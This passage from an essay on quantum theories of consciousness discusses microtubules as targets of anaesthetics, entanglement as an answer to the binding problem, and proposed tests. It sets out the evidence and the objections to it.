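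Ma and Wang report that later work with other microtubule drugs broadly reproduced the effect in mice. They also report that surgical patients who had earlier received taxanes, cancer drugs that stabilise microtubules, had altered sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics. In an older study of breast cancer patients, those who had taken taxanes needed more opioid painkillers and their blood pressure rose more when surgeons cut into them, but they didn't need more anaesthetic. Patients given taxanes may also differ from others in their illness and the other drugs they take.

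Wiest argues more broadly that microtubules are the main target of inhaled anaesthetics. Across very different anaesthetics, potency closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, which suggests that they all act at a similar oily site. Half a dose of one anaesthetic plus half a dose of another also has the effect of a full dose, even when the two affect a particular ion channel very differently. A computer model of how several anaesthetics bind to tubulin predicted their potencies. Wiest accepts that other targets contribute, since mice without working versions of one type of receptor are somewhat resistant to isoflurane.

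The pattern is striking, but many proteins have oily pockets. A successful computer model of binding also doesn't show that binding to tubulin makes a person unconscious. Wiest adds that the same gases stop single-celled organisms and plants from moving, and sees this as a sign that microtubules are a very old basis for experience. It could equally mean that the gases interfere with basic processes in all cells, whether or not those processes are related to consciousness.

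Microtubules might also matter for ordinary reasons. They carry proteins and transmitter to synapses, so a drug that alters them for days could change how neurons signal. Khan and colleagues accept that their result is compatible with classical theories. They answer that isoflurane seems to weaken synapses by other routes, but epothilone could already have changed the synapses before the rats breathed isoflurane. To connect the delay with a quantum state, researchers would have to measure that state in a living brain and show that epothilone preserved it while the neurons' signals stayed the same.

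### Entanglement and the unity of experience

Wiest wants a quantum theory mainly because of the binding problem. Like those who look to the brain's electric field for an answer, he thinks a unified experience needs a physical basis that is itself a single thing. An entangled state seems to qualify, because describing its parts doesn't fully describe it. Wiest argues that if one entangled state extended across many neurons, everything those neurons represent could belong to one experience.

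He thinks this would solve a problem for panprotopsychism, the view that the basic constituents of the world have properties from which experience can arise. If each particle has some tiny ingredient of experience, it is hard to see how billions of these ingredients could make up one person's experience of seeing an apple. Entangled particles would already form a whole.

Mitchell Porter, who once worked for Hameroff, worries that entanglement provides too much unity, which would give it the same problem as the electric field in keeping different people's experiences separate. Decoherence makes this worse because a particle that decoheres becomes entangled with its surroundings, so entanglement extends beyond the neuron and even the skull. To explain unity, Wiest therefore needs a special kind of entanglement that is shielded from everything else, which brings back the question of how long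 such a state can last. Parra hopes entanglement will turn out to provide just the right amount of unity.

Wiest also cites what he regards as direct evidence of a large entangled state in the brain. Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez used a brain scanner with settings designed to pick up only signals from entangled nuclei. They found a signal that followed the heartbeat, was linked to being awake, and was clearer in people with better short-term memory. A critic replied that blood flow and the brain's movement with each heartbeat could produce similar signals without entanglement. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent, peer-reviewed replication.

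Quantum processing might have helped our ancestors survive, which would explain why it evolved. For example, Wiest notes that 100 neurons in a standard model of a classical memory network can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum network could in theory store vastly more. He also notes that the mathematics of quantum probability describes some human errors well, such as judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. But an ordinary computer can use the same formulas, so the fit doesn't show that anything in the brain is in a superposition. Wiest treats these points as circumstantial.

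### From quantum states to beliefs about experience

Derek Shiller, in a comment on Parra's essay, asks how quantum facts could explain what people believe about their experience. If someone believes an apple looks red because it does look red to them, and the look of red is a quantum state, then that state must influence the large-scale brain activity that makes up the belief. It has to affect the right neurons in the right way, not just add a little noise, and Shiller sees no obvious way for it to do that. Without such an influence, people would believe they had qualia whether or not they did. Parra replies that he expects the mechanism not to be obvious.

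Wiest proposes that microtubules could respond to electrical activity at a neuron's membrane and might affect how likely the neuron is to release transmitter. He cites experiments on cultured neurons in which stimulating microtubules at particular frequencies changed the voltage across cell membranes. Replication by other laboratories would show that microtubules can influence firing, but not that they carry any information about how an apple looks.

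A quantum theory that answered Shiller would face the same difficulty as McFadden's electric field theory. An emulation that correctly calculated the quantum state's effects would describe red just as a person does, without having the state. Unlike McFadden, a quantum theorist could reply that no ordinary computer could calculate those effects if the state involves thousands of entangled units and the calculation has no shortcuts. Classical emulations would then get people's behaviour wrong, and engineers would find out.

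In 2024 the physicist Hartmut Neven, together with Koch and others, proposed a more direct test. They suggest that experience arises when a superposition forms, whereas Penrose thinks it arises when one collapses. If they are right, entangling a person's brain with a quantum computer should enlarge the superposition and make the person's experience richer. The person could then report whether their experience had changed. Nobody can build such a link today, and the proposal assumes that the brain contains suitable quantum states.

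The test would also have trouble relying on what the person reports. According to quantum mechanics, merely being entangled with a distant device can't change the probability of anything the person does, including what they say. For the person to report something new, the device has to send signals that change how their neurons fire. But those signals would produce a new report whichever theory is right, and an ordinary computer that sent the same signals would get the same report.
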